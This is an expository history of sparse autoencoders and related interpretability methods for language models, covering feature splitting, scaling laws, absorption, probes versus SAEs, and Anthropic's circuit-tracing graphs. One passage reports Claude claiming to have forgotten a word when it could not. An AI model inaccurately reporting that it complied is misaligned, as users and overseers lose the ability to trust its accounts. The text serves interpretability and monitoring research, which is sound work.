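Older dictionary learning methods search for the best f separately for each vector, often in hundreds of steps, while an SAE estimates it in one step. Bricken and colleagues tried several of the older methods but chose the SAE because it can handle very large datasets and resembles the MLP layers of a language model. They worried that a more powerful search might recover features that the model itself cannot access.

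### From images to words to BERT

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) build on sparse coding research, which Barez and colleagues trace to Olshausen and Field's 1996 paper. Neuroscientists used sparse coding to study neurons in the visual cortex. Language researchers later applied it to word vectors, which represent each word as one fixed list of numbers. *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (2015) converted these into longer vectors whose entries are mostly zero, using the same kind of penalty as an SAE. In one example from this line of work, the vector for "apple" is a weighted sum of "dessert", "organism", "fruit", "mobile & IT" and a remainder. Subramanian and colleagues used an SAE to find components like these.

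A transformer's activations are harder to decompose because they change with the context. In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) learned a single dictionary for all the layers of a 12-layer BERT. Bruno Olshausen, who co-wrote the 1996 work, was on the team.

Many of the directions had recognisable meanings. One responded to "left" as a verb. By layer 4, its activation alone could separate the verb from other uses of "left" about as well as a BERT model with extra training for the task. Another responded to unit conversions such as "56 inches (140 cm)". None of its 200 strongest examples in layer 4 or layer 6 fitted this pattern, but 95.5% of those in layer 10 did.

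The team also wrote sentences to test its descriptions. A direction for strings of adjectives had an activation of 9.5 on a music review that called an album "exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun". The activation was 9.2 when the team substituted other positive adjectives, and zero on an unrelated sentence.

Yun and colleagues had several of the ideas that later became central. They pointed out that skip connections make a layer's output the sum of all earlier changes, nine months before Elhage and colleagues published their framework. Their paper's subtitle describes an activation as a "linear superposition" of factors.

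### What was missing in 2021

A lack of motivation is a more plausible explanation than a lack of technical knowledge, since one of the inventors of sparse coding worked on the paper. Yun and colleagues offered dictionary learning as a visualisation tool to supplement probes. They observed that BERT's individual dimensions had no clear meaning, but they had no theory of why, and no reason to think that a model might contain far more features than dimensions. According to Bricken and colleagues, the 2021 dictionary had fewer entries than the space it described had dimensions, in which case it could not have listed all the features of a model in superposition.

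The validation was also limited. Yun and colleagues mostly looked at the examples that activated each direction most strongly, and they did not remove a direction to see whether BERT's predictions changed. As with probes, the patterns they found in the activations might therefore play no part in the computation.

In September 2022, the theory of superposition gave researchers a reason to try dictionary learning. In December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge published *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim research report from the AI safety company Conjecture. They first trained an SAE to reconstruct artificial data that contained twice as many features as dimensions. They thought the SAE might reconstruct the data well using the wrong directions, but to their "slight surprise" it recovered the true ones.

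It did so across an almost tenfold range of the penalty λ and with dictionaries that had up to eight times as many entries as there were true features. Because the true features were known, the results could be checked against them, a test that Yun and colleagues had lacked.

The results on a real language model were poor. When the Conjecture team trained dictionaries on a small six-layer transformer, dictionaries of different sizes often contained quite different features, and none of the team's indicators behaved as they had on the artificial data. One of the three researchers later wrote that the SAEs were probably undertrained. The team had also divided the penalty by the size of the dictionary, which made good settings harder to find.

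Conjecture therefore had the theory and a suitable method but apparently trained too little, while Yun and colleagues had a working method without the theory. Neither attempt was enough, as one would expect if ideas and compute are complements. But the next paper showed that the missing training required little compute.

A shortage of interested people is hard to separate from a shortage of motivation. Bricken and colleagues list two partial replications of Conjecture's work, one by Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Smith and the other by Robert Huben, followed by Smith's experiments on a six-layer model. All three researchers then worked on the first of the autumn papers.

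### Under an hour on one GPU

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) studied the residual streams of two public models, Pythia-70M (512 dimensions) and Pythia-410M (1,024 dimensions). They trained each SAE on 5 to 50 million activation vectors. This took less than an hour on one graphics processor, so Yun and colleagues could presumably have done training on this scale in 2021.

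The team compared the features with other directions using OpenAI's explain-and-simulate score, with GPT-4 as the explainer and GPT-3.5 as the simulator. SAE features scored well above the stream's coordinates, random directions, and the directions found by two standard statistical methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). The advantage shrank with depth. By layer 4 of the small model, ICA did about as well, and in the last layer the SAE barely beat the alternatives.

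The scores were not high in absolute terms either. The first five features in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The highest-scoring feature responded to the number 5, but also to some personal names and nouns. The score also favours explanations that are too broad, a weakness that Huang and colleagues identified in OpenAI's project.

The causal test did not depend on any descriptions. It used sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", where the model should continue with "Bob". The procedure had four steps:

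1. Run the model on a version with a different name, such as "Vanessa" in place of "Bob", and save the activation of every SAE feature in one layer.
2. Run the original sentence up to that layer.
3. Change a chosen set of features to their saved values and let the model finish.
4. Measure how close its predictions are to those for the "Vanessa" sentence.

If a few features encode the name, changing only those should be enough to change the model's output. In layer 11 of Pythia-410M, the sparse autoencoder (SAE) needed fewer and smaller changes than PCA to get equally close to the target output. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage, so the result depended on the penalty, not just on the larger number of directions.

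The SAEs also lost information. When the team replaced the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with their reconstruction, perplexity rose from 25 to 40. This is a large loss, since perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. MLP layers were harder still, and in some of their dictionaries with twice as many features as neurons, more than half of the features were almost never active.

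### Eight billion activations

Bricken and colleagues studied the MLP, the part that the 2021 framework could not explain. They described a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP as, in some sense, the simplest language model that they profoundly did not understand.

The team had first spent considerable time trying to build models without superposition, but concluded that this would not make neurons interpretable. Suppose a model has one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features, each calling for a different next token. If the neuron responds only to the first feature, the model predicts that token correctly and guesses among the other three the rest of the time, for a loss of ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it responds to the first two, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even without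 superposition. This result took one line of algebra and some small experiments, and it saved the team from using more compute on the wrong approach.

In "Towards Monosemanticity", Bricken and colleagues analysed a model with 512 MLP neurons. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features, each on 8 billion activation vectors from 40 million passages of text. That was at least 160 times as many vectors as Cunningham and colleagues had used. The largest SAE had about 134 million weights, roughly a thousand times as many as the MLP it was decomposing.

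Most of the analysis covered a dictionary of 4,096 features. One responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activated the feature. At high activations, the share rose to 98%. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. No neuron had a similar role, and only one had any Arabic among the 20 examples that activated it most strongly.

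The authors chose that feature because it was easy to check. For a fairer sample, one of them rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which, using examples from the whole range of activation instead of only the strongest. The median score was 12 out of 14 for features and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant that he could not form a hypothesis. Anthropic's Claude also predicted feature activations much better than neuron activations.

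On the reconstruction measure of coverage, this dictionary preserved 79% of the MLP's contribution to the model's predictions, and the largest dictionary preserved 94.5%. But the baseline is the model with the whole MLP removed, which does so much damage that high percentages are easier to reach. In informal tests, a transformer with a much smaller MLP could reach similar percentages.

A control experiment raised a more serious problem. The team shuffled the transformer's weights, so that it no longer computed anything useful, and trained an SAE on it. The shuffled model's median feature got a higher automated score than the trained model's. Many of the shuffled model's features responded to a single token, which made them easy to describe. Human raters still scored the trained model's features higher, and the shuffled model's features had no sensible effect on its output.

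*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) found the same problem more widely, with broadly similar quality scores for random and trained transformers across model sizes and layers. A high score may reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the model has learned, so Cunningham and colleagues' automated comparison is weaker evidence than it seemed in 2023. Tests that change a feature and observe the effect on the output are more convincing.

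Two other checks support the 2023 features. Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer from a different random start. The median feature had a correlation of 0.72 with its nearest match in the second model, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Neel Nanda, who was not on the team, replicated the main results on another one-layer model, where 92% of features drew on more than ten neurons. However, more than half of his features belonged to a rarely active cluster that he could not interpret.

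### Feature splitting

As the dictionaries grew, single features split into several more specific ones. The dictionary of 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The dictionary of 4,096 had three. One responded mainly to letters and another to digits. This split makes sense because the tokeniser merges neighbouring digits, so a single-digit token is unlikely to come before another digit. The third puzzled the team until they decoded its examples and found ordinary text. The dictionary of 16,384 had many more features for base64.

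Bricken and colleagues used the term "feature splitting" for cases where one feature in a small dictionary became several more specific features in a larger one. For example, the smallest dictionary had one feature for the word "the" in mathematical writing, while larger dictionaries had separate features for "the" in machine learning and other fields. One dictionary had over a hundred features for "the" in different contexts.

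"Towards Monosemanticity" (2023) conjectured that a model's "true features" form tight clusters, and that a small dictionary covers each cluster with one general feature. If so, a small dictionary is a useful summary, and its exact size matters less. The conjecture also implied that the 2022 theory was incomplete, because its toy models had spread unrelated features evenly and had not shown how features with similar effects would crowd together.

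Splitting may also mean that there is no correct list of features. If every larger dictionary divides the features again, researchers cannot use the number of features to tell how much of the model they have covered. When Cunningham and colleagues varied the penalty, accuracy and sparsity traded off smoothly, and no setting stood out as the right one. They took this as some evidence against a single correct decomposition.

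In this case, more compute led researchers to ask a new question. With only the smallest dictionary, they would have seen one base64 feature and had no reason to ask whether it was really several.

### Two teams at once

Cunningham and colleagues published in September 2023, and Bricken and colleagues on 4 October. When two groups make the same discovery at about the same time, it suggests that neither group was essential and that a common cause had made the discovery easy. That cause could have been an idea or cheaper computation.

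The two groups were connected. The theory of superposition motivated both, and Sharkey, who led the Conjecture report, co-wrote one of the papers. Trenton Bricken had commented on that report before its publication. Anthropic's team described the other project as a parallel investigation by colleagues, and credited Sharkey's group with focusing on SAEs while Anthropic still treated them as one option among several.

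This makes the timing weaker evidence than two isolated discoveries would be, but it suggests that a shared idea was the cause. The groups had very different resources. If large-scale compute had been the main obstacle, Anthropic should have had a clear advantage, yet the group whose runs took under an hour published first. A difference of a few weeks proves little about who was ahead, but it shows that the first results did not require a large laboratory.

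The timing doesn't rule out compute altogether. Both teams used large language models to score thousands of features, a method OpenAI had published only a few months earlier. Those models existed because companies had spent heavily on training them for commercial reasons, so compute that others had paid for helped with validation, one of the things missing in 2021.

One of the Conjecture authors later estimated that their report, which introduced the method to this part of the field, had brought progress forward by only 0.1 to 4 months. This suggests that once the theory was public, someone would soon have tried an SAE anyway.

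### An old method with a new reason

The history supports two interpretations. The first is that progress depended on a new idea. The mathematics was decades old and the necessary hardware was modest, but few people applied dictionary learning to transformers until they had a theory that features outnumber neurons and that sparsity makes it possible to recover them. The theory also changed the goal from looking for interesting patterns, as Yun and colleagues had, to listing the model's features as completely as possible.

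The second interpretation is closer to Sutton's. An SAE is a general learning method that contains almost no human knowledge about language. It found features for base64, and even for base64 that encodes text, without being designed to look for them. It worked better than inspecting neurons by hand or trying to design polysemanticity away. Bricken and colleagues wrote that "scale really matters", because more training data made the features look sharper and easier to interpret. Larger dictionaries found rarer features, and even the largest did not seem to have found all of the model's features.

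Their remark about data was a subjective judgement, though, and they changed other things besides scale. They periodically reset features that had stopped responding, gave the encoder and decoder separate weights, and added the bias b_d after the SAE failed without it on toy data. Cunningham and colleagues, who mostly used a simpler design, got poor results on MLPs. Nobody tested how much of the difference came from 160 times more data and how much from better engineering.

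The first interpretation explains the timing better, because the main change between 2021 and 2023 was in what researchers were looking for, and the earliest successful runs were small. The second explains more of what happened after those runs, since rare features and feature splitting became visible only with large dictionaries.

Bricken and colleagues expected scale to matter even more from then on. They calculated that an SAE with 100 features per neuron, applied to one MLP layer of 10,000 neurons, would have about 20 billion parameters. Because many features are rare, training it might also require a large part of the model's original training data, and could take more compute than training the model itself. They concluded that much of mechanistic interpretability would now depend on "a difficult engineering and scaling problem", a kind of problem the largest AI companies already knew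 how to work on.

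## Scaling dictionaries to large models, 2024 to 2026

Bricken and colleagues expected dictionary learning to become a problem of engineering and scale. Between May 2024 and December 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on far larger models than the one-layer transformer used in 2023. They had a working method and more hardware than any earlier interpretability project. If a shortage of compute was holding the field back, the extra hardware should have helped.

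### From one layer to GPT-4

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model from Anthropic. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. The next month, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) described an SAE with 16 million features, which OpenAI calls latents, trained for GPT-4 on 40 billion tokens.

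Google DeepMind trained SAEs for others to use, because few researchers outside industry could afford to train a full set. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) covered every layer of two open models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and some layers of a third with 27 billion. The project used more than a fifth of GPT-3's training compute and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations.

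Its successor, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), covers all sizes of the Gemma 3 family, again up to 27 billion parameters. Producing it required storing about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as before. The SAEs and related tools have over a trillion parameters in total, more than ten times as many as the ten models they cover combined.

### What the scaling laws measure

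A scaling law is a formula that predicts how some measure changes with size, data or compute. Language model developers use scaling laws to plan expensive training runs, and Templeton and colleagues did the same for SAEs. The SAEs' training loss fell roughly as a power of compute, and the team used this trend to decide how long to train the largest dictionary.

Gao and colleagues fitted a more detailed formula to SAEs trained on GPT-4 until they stopped improving. It gives the error L for a dictionary of n features, of which k are active on each token:

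L = exp(−0.50 + 0.26·ln k − 0.017·ln n − 0.042·ln k·ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085·ln k)

An error of 1 means the SAE does no better than always predicting the average activation, and 0 means perfect reconstruction. The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second does not contain n, so it sets a floor that no number of features can lower. The formula gives these errors:

| Features in the dictionary | Error with 32 active | Error with 128 active |
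|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| About 1 million | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| About 16.8 million | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| About 1 billion (extrapolated) | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Unlimited (extrapolated) | 0.20 | 0.18 |

With 32 active features, expanding the dictionary from one million features to sixteen million removes only about a sixth of the error. The team had not been sure that there would be a floor below which the error could not fall. They suggest that the activations may contain unstructured noise, or some structure other than sparse directions. The floor may not matter much if it comes from noise, but a larger dictionary of the same kind will not capture the other structure if that is the cause.

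Returns also diminish before the error approaches its floor. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) studied embeddings of whole texts, which are easier to work with than a language model's internal activations. The error scaled as compute raised to a power between −0.11 and −0.16. At those rates, halving the error takes about 76 to 550 times as much compute.

None of these formulas measures understanding. Templeton and colleagues call their loss a proxy and have little confidence it is the best one. They tried a different sparsity penalty that improved the proxy measures but made the features less interpretable, for reasons they could not identify. Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case of an infinitely large dictionary with a separate entry for every possible activation. Such a dictionary would have zero error with a single active feature but would explain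 nothing.

With k fixed, Gao and colleagues needed a larger dictionary to reach the same error on a larger model, and the error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. As with OpenAI's neuron labels, some of the extra analysis compute offsets the added difficulty of larger models.

### Bridges, bugs and addition

The dictionaries contained features that nobody had found in small models. One of Claude's features responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Chinese, Russian and several other languages. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. When Templeton and colleagues fixed this feature at ten times its highest normal value, Claude described itself as the bridge.

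Another feature responded to the misspelled variable "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme code, but not to the same typo in an English sentence. It also responded to errors that involved no misspelling, such as division by zero. Raising the feature on correct code made Claude produce an error message, and suppressing it on faulty code made Claude give the answer the code would have returned without the bug.

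A third feature tracked addition, even in a function that only called another function to do the adding. When the team raised the feature's activation while Claude was working out the output of a function that multiplies 1 by 2, Claude answered 3 and explained that the function returned the sum.

The team based its description of each feature on the inputs that activate it, but the descriptions also correctly predicted the effects of changing that feature. Most features did not closely match any single neuron. In a random sample from the smallest dictionary, 82% had no neuron in any earlier layer whose activations correlated with theirs above 0.3.

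Dictionary size affected which features appeared. The dictionaries with 4 and 34 million features had a group of features about earthquakes that was missing from the smallest one. In four categories, including chemical elements and foods, a concept had about a 50% chance of getting its own feature when it made up roughly one token in N, where N is the number of features that ever activate (about 12 million for the largest dictionary).

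This rule can be used to estimate roughly how much compute full coverage would take. Suppose an SAE needs the same number of examples to learn each concept. A concept that is ten times rarer then requires ten times as many features and ten times as much data. Compute grows with the product of the two, so it increases a hundredfold. Reaching concepts that appear once in a billion tokens would take about 83 times as many active features as Anthropic had and about 7,000 times as much compute.

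Gao and colleagues found a somewhat slower increase. On GPT-4, the training data needed grew as the number of features to the power 0.65, so ten times as many features required about 45 times as much compute. They expect this trend to break down eventually, because there would be fewer and fewer useful examples of each feature.

Templeton and colleagues thought they had probably found orders of magnitude fewer features than Claude 3 Sonnet contains. The model could name every London borough, but their largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. Combinations of features may represent the missing boroughs, just as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. The team still expected finding all the features in all the layers to take much more compute than training Claude had, and concluded that the field needed far more efficient algorithms.

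### The part left over

All three of Anthropic's SAEs explained at least 65% of the variation in Claude's activations. To test how much an SAE's unexplained variation matters, Gao and colleagues replaced the activations in one layer of GPT-4 with the reconstruction from their 16-million-feature SAE. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute.

The same SAE scored 98.2% on the older, more lenient measure of coverage, whose baseline is a model with the whole layer set to zero. A reader who saw only this figure would think the work was almost finished.

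Wes Gurnee had found a related problem in GPT-2 earlier in 2024. Replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction changed the model's predictions much more than adding a random error of the same size did. The SAE's errors therefore seem to fall disproportionately on directions that the model uses.

### Better designs at the same size

Some early problems came from the SAE's design, and researchers fixed them without making it larger. One was dead features, which stop activating and waste compute. Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it did not activate on a sample of 10 million tokens. By this standard, 2% of the features in their smallest dictionary were dead, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. Increasing the dictionary eightfold, from 4 to 34 million features, therefore increased the number of live features only about fourfold.

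Gao and colleagues started each feature with matching encoder and decoder directions, and added a second loss that trains dead features on whatever the live ones fail to reconstruct. Up to 90% of features died in their experiments without such measures, compared with 7% in the largest dictionary with them. OpenAI's SAE therefore had about 15 million live features, more than Anthropic's, even though Anthropic's was twice the size. The companies studied different models, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests how much a change in training can help.

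Another problem was the penalty on feature activations, which makes an SAE underestimate strong features. Several designs avoid this by changing the rule for which features count as active. TopK keeps the k largest encoder outputs on every token and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU gives each feature a threshold and leaves any value above it unchanged. Suppose the encoder produces these outputs for two tokens, and all the thresholds happen to be 1:

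| | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder outputs | 5, 0.4, 0.2 | 4, 3, 2 |
| ReLU | 5, 0.4, 0.2 | 4, 3, 2 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 5, 0.4, 0 | 4, 3, 0 |
| JumpReLU | 5, 0, 0 | 4, 3, 2 |

TopK must keep exactly two features per token, so it keeps a weak feature on the first token and drops a strong one on the second. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement is probably not ideal. A later variant, Batch TopK, applies the limit across many tokens together. Here it would keep the four largest of the six values, the same ones JumpReLU keeps.

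Gao and colleagues compared TopK with the ReLU design of 2023. With 32,768 features and the same number active in both designs, TopK had the lower error. Its error also fell faster than ReLU's when they enlarged the dictionary and kept 128 features active. The two designs have matrices of the same size and use about the same compute per training token, so this is close to a comparison at equal compute. Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey had published the k-sparse autoencoder in 2013, so TopK was another old idea that language-model researchers took up late.

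Comparisons between the newer designs are less clear. Barez and colleagues report that JumpReLU gives the best reconstruction at a given sparsity but needs the most tuning, while TopK needs the least. A fair comparison at equal compute would include the tuning runs and might favour TopK. Barez and colleagues also warn that better reconstruction at a given sparsity does not reliably make SAEs more useful for other tasks.

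### Absorption

Feature absorption shows why the two can come apart. An SAE may have a feature for words that start with S that does not activate on "short", because a separate feature for "short" has taken over its role. An SAE has an incentive to learn this. Let p and c be perpendicular directions of length 1 for "starts with S" and "short", and suppose the activation for "short" is p + c. The SAE can represent it in two ways:

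- Two features, p and c, each with an activation of 1. The activations add up to 2.
- One feature in the direction (p + c)/√2, with an activation of √2, or about 1.41.

The reconstruction is perfect in both cases, but the second uses one feature instead of two and has a lower penalty. Training therefore favours a "starts with S" feature with unpredictable gaps. Anyone using such a feature as a detector, for instance to monitor a model for fraud, could miss the cases common enough to get their own features.

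Adding features does not remove this incentive, and it leaves more room for special cases like "short". David Chanin and colleagues, who identified absorption in 2024, found that changing an SAE's size or sparsity was not enough to fix the problem.

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, change the training objective instead. The first features in the dictionary have to reconstruct the activation by themselves, then a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary. If x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m features, the loss adds up the errors for several values of m:

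L = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

If "starts with S" is in the first group and "short" is not, the first group has to account for the S in "short" without the "short" feature, so training favors activating the general feature. Google DeepMind adopted a version of this loss in 2025, and its *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the purpose was to reduce absorption.

In SAEBench, a 2025 benchmark for SAEs, Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs did slightly worse than other designs on the usual measures of reconstruction and sparsity. But they did much better at keeping concepts separate, and this advantage grew with dictionary size. A laboratory that chose its design by the scaling laws would have rejected Matryoshka SAEs despite this advantage.

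### Different seeds, different features

Training an SAE starts from random numbers that depend on a seed. If SAEs discovered the features that a model uses, two runs on the same activations with different seeds should produce nearly the same dictionary. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the features appear in both runs. Frequent features with clear meanings are the most stable. Rare features vary a lot, and they are most of what larger dictionaries add.

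Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) found that dictionaries with 131,000 features, trained on part of Llama 3 8B with different random seeds, shared only 30% of their features. TopK dictionaries, which reconstructed better than ReLU ones, also varied more across seeds, even at the same sparsity. Barez and colleagues add that a comparison cannot show which design is better if the gap between two designs is smaller than the gap between two runs of one design, and that few published comparisons check for this.

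One explanation is that sparse solutions are unique only if the directions in the dictionary are far enough from parallel. In a crowded dictionary, several short lists of features can add up to the same activation, and which of them the SAE learns may depend on the seed. This matters a great deal for a claim about one particular feature, but it may not matter for a rough map of a model's concepts, since broad groups of features are more consistent across seeds.

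*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* found that SAE features can score well even when a network has learned nothing. The later version has a more careful title, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), which presents the result as a finding about the scores and not only about SAEs. This objection does not apply to the steering experiments on Claude, because steering the features of an untrained network could not make it confuse multiplication with addition.

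### Probes and prompts

By 2025, researchers were asking whether SAEs outperformed simpler tools on any practical task. They usually compared SAEs with linear probes trained on the raw activations. An SAE loses some of the information a probe can use, so it can help only if its features make the right direction easier to find.

Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), using 113 datasets. They chose conditions in which a ready-made list of concepts ought to help: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. SAE probes outperformed standard methods on some datasets. But when the team picked the most promising method for each dataset, adding SAE probes to the standard options did not consistently improve the results. The team got similar results without SAEs on two other tasks where they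 had appeared to help, exposing mislabelled data and misleading correlations.

On AxBench, SAEs were worse than prompting and fine-tuning at steering models, and they also did poorly at detecting concepts. One of the best detection methods subtracted the average activation without the concept from the average activation with it.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on SAEs in March 2025. The team wanted to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of requests absent from the training examples. Linear probes on the raw activations were almost perfect. Probes that used a few SAE features could fit the training examples but did worse on unfamiliar requests. Probes on the SAE's full reconstruction also did worse, which suggests the SAE had discarded relevant information. Training SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

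The Google DeepMind team lowered the priority of fundamental research on SAEs. It thought the field had invested too much in them, though it did not call them useless. Nine months later, it released Gemma Scope 2 as a resource for other researchers and repeated in the announcement that such tools were no longer a research priority. The team recommended dictionaries of 262,000 features for most users, although versions with a million are available. It suggested that users tracing circuits may prefer 16,000, because the computation needed for the analysis can grow very large.

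### What defenders answer

These tests all start from a concept the researcher already has in mind, but defenders of SAEs say that SAEs are for discovering unknown ones. Kenny Peng and colleagues make this argument in a 2025 paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. Barez and colleagues largely agree, and recommend probes and other supervised methods when the concept is known.

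Templeton and colleagues asked Claude to forget a word, which it cannot do, and it claimed to have complied. They noticed that a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the answer. When they increased the feature's activation, Claude produced the word and explained that it could not forget things. They would not have known in advance to build a probe for internal conflict.

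Another part of the defence is that, although training an SAE takes a lot of compute, it then supplies millions of directions, and finding the relevant one may take only a prompt or two. In a few case studies, Templeton and colleagues built directions by subtraction from the same handful of examples they had used to find a feature. They could not interpret any of these directions, and most failed to steer Claude as intended. The simple methods had more examples in the later benchmarks, which may be why they did better there.

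Steering with SAEs may also have worked badly because researchers picked the wrong features. Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov argued in 2025 that a feature that responds to a concept in the input may have little effect on the output. When they kept only features with a clear effect on the output, steering improved two- to threefold and became competitive with supervised methods. They used existing SAEs, so the improvement came from distinguishing better between kinds of features, not from more training.

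The defence based on discovery is reasonable, but it is harder to test, because no benchmark can list the unknown concepts in advance. Using dictionaries for discovery also makes their weaknesses in coverage and stability more serious, because a search for unknown dangers depends on how complete and reliable the dictionary is, whereas a probe for a known concept can succeed even if nobody knows what else the model represents.

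Results from 2026 have not restored the earlier confidence. Arora, Wu and colleagues found that circuits made of ordinary neurons can be as small as circuits made of SAE features, which removed an apparent advantage of SAEs. Barez and colleagues still describe SAEs as a standard tool, but advise researchers to present the features as one valid approximation and not as the model's true features.

Some researchers see more promise in changing both the model and the SAE than in changing the SAE alone. Miller and colleagues (2026) train a language model and its SAE together, with a constraint that keeps the dictionary's directions close to perpendicular. This makes it more likely that each activation has only one sparse description, which a larger dictionary cannot guarantee. However, the resulting explanation describes the retrained model and may not apply to the original.

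## New ways to explain computation, 2025 to 2026

A dictionary of features describes what a model represents at one point, but not how the features at one layer produce those at the next. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a poor tool for explaining how, because MLPs lie between the layers they describe. MLPs are nonlinear, which stopped the path expansion of 2021 and also means that a single number cannot describe how strongly one SAE feature affects another.

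### A substitute for the MLPs

A transcoder is a sparse network that receives an MLP's input and learns to produce the MLP's output, whereas an SAE learns to reproduce its own input. Each transcoder feature therefore represents part of the MLP's computation, and researchers can trace the connections between features without going through the MLP's neurons.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from Anthropic, used a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one. If x_l is the stream at layer l, the feature activations a_l and the estimated MLP output ŷ_l are:

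a_l = JumpReLU(E_l · x_l)

ŷ_l = D_(1→l) · a_1 + D_(2→l) · a_2 + … + D_(l→l) · a_l

E_l is the encoder for layer l, and D_(k→l) contains the directions that features of layer k write at layer l. Training minimises the squared error between ŷ_l and the MLP's real output, summed over all layers, plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive. The team trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

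A replacement model uses the transcoder in place of the original model's MLPs but keeps its attention heads. The best replacement for the 18-layer model had the same top next-token prediction as the original on 50% of test prompts. To exclude easy cases, the test used only prompts where the original's top prediction was correct but had a probability below 80%.

A substitute that disagrees with the original model half the time cannot explain it, so the team built a local replacement model for each prompt they studied. This model adds an error term at every layer and token position to restore what the transcoder missed. It also freezes the attention weights and layer normalisation scale factors at their values from the original run. Its outputs then match the original's exactly, and every effect of one feature on another is linear before the second feature applies its threshold. Ameisen and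 colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but may diverge from it elsewhere.

They computed an attribution graph from the local model. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the error terms and the candidate output tokens. An edge's strength is its source's activation times a weight that is fixed for that prompt, and a feature's input is the sum of the edges into it. For example, if one source has an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5, and another has an activation of 4 and a weight of −0.25, the edges are 3 and −1 and the feature's input is 2.

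Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. An algorithm removes the nodes and edges with little influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold, and the remaining graph explains about 20% less of the behaviour. Hundreds of nodes often remain, and researchers label them and group similar ones by hand.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

One of the paper's graphs explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=". The model works out the last digit and the approximate size of the answer separately:

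1. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that pair of digits, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5.
2. Features for the rough size of each number activate others for their approximate total, including one for sums near 92.
3. These paths meet at a feature for sums ending in 95, and the model answers 95.

The feature for the pair of digits is there for a mathematical reason. Before the threshold, a feature that reads the two numbers directly has an input of the form g(a, b) = u(a) + v(b) + c. It follows that:

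g(1, 4) + g(2, 3) = g(1, 3) + g(2, 4)

Assume the threshold is zero. If the feature responds to both 1+4 and 2+3, the left side is positive, so at least one term on the right must be positive too. A feature for "the sum is 5" would therefore also respond to 1+3 or 2+4. This means no feature can detect a sum in one step, and the model needs an intermediate step that recognises particular pairs.

The team tested the graph by reversing the sign of chosen features in the real model. Reversing "ends in 6" disrupted the last-digit path, left the path for size mostly intact, and changed the answer to 98. The model would give that answer if it added 9 to 9 for the last digit and kept the original tens digit. By the same logic, reversing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but it gave 91, so the team warned against reading too much into the exact numbers.

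Nikankin and colleagues had already found similar arithmetic shortcuts by studying neurons. The graph added how such shortcuts connect. Addition is unusually easy to check, because the team that built the graph could record each feature's response to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Before doing this, they thought the feature for the pair 6 and 9 detected any sum ending in 5. They expected worse mistakes with vaguer concepts, such as the many kinds of refusal.

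### What the graphs leave out

Because the attention weights are frozen, a graph shows what information moved between positions but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but misses the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt", which an induction head uses to find "Sally". Researchers could explain this in two-layer models in 2021, so the team called the result "a kind of regression". On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph likewise traced the answer to the letter B but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

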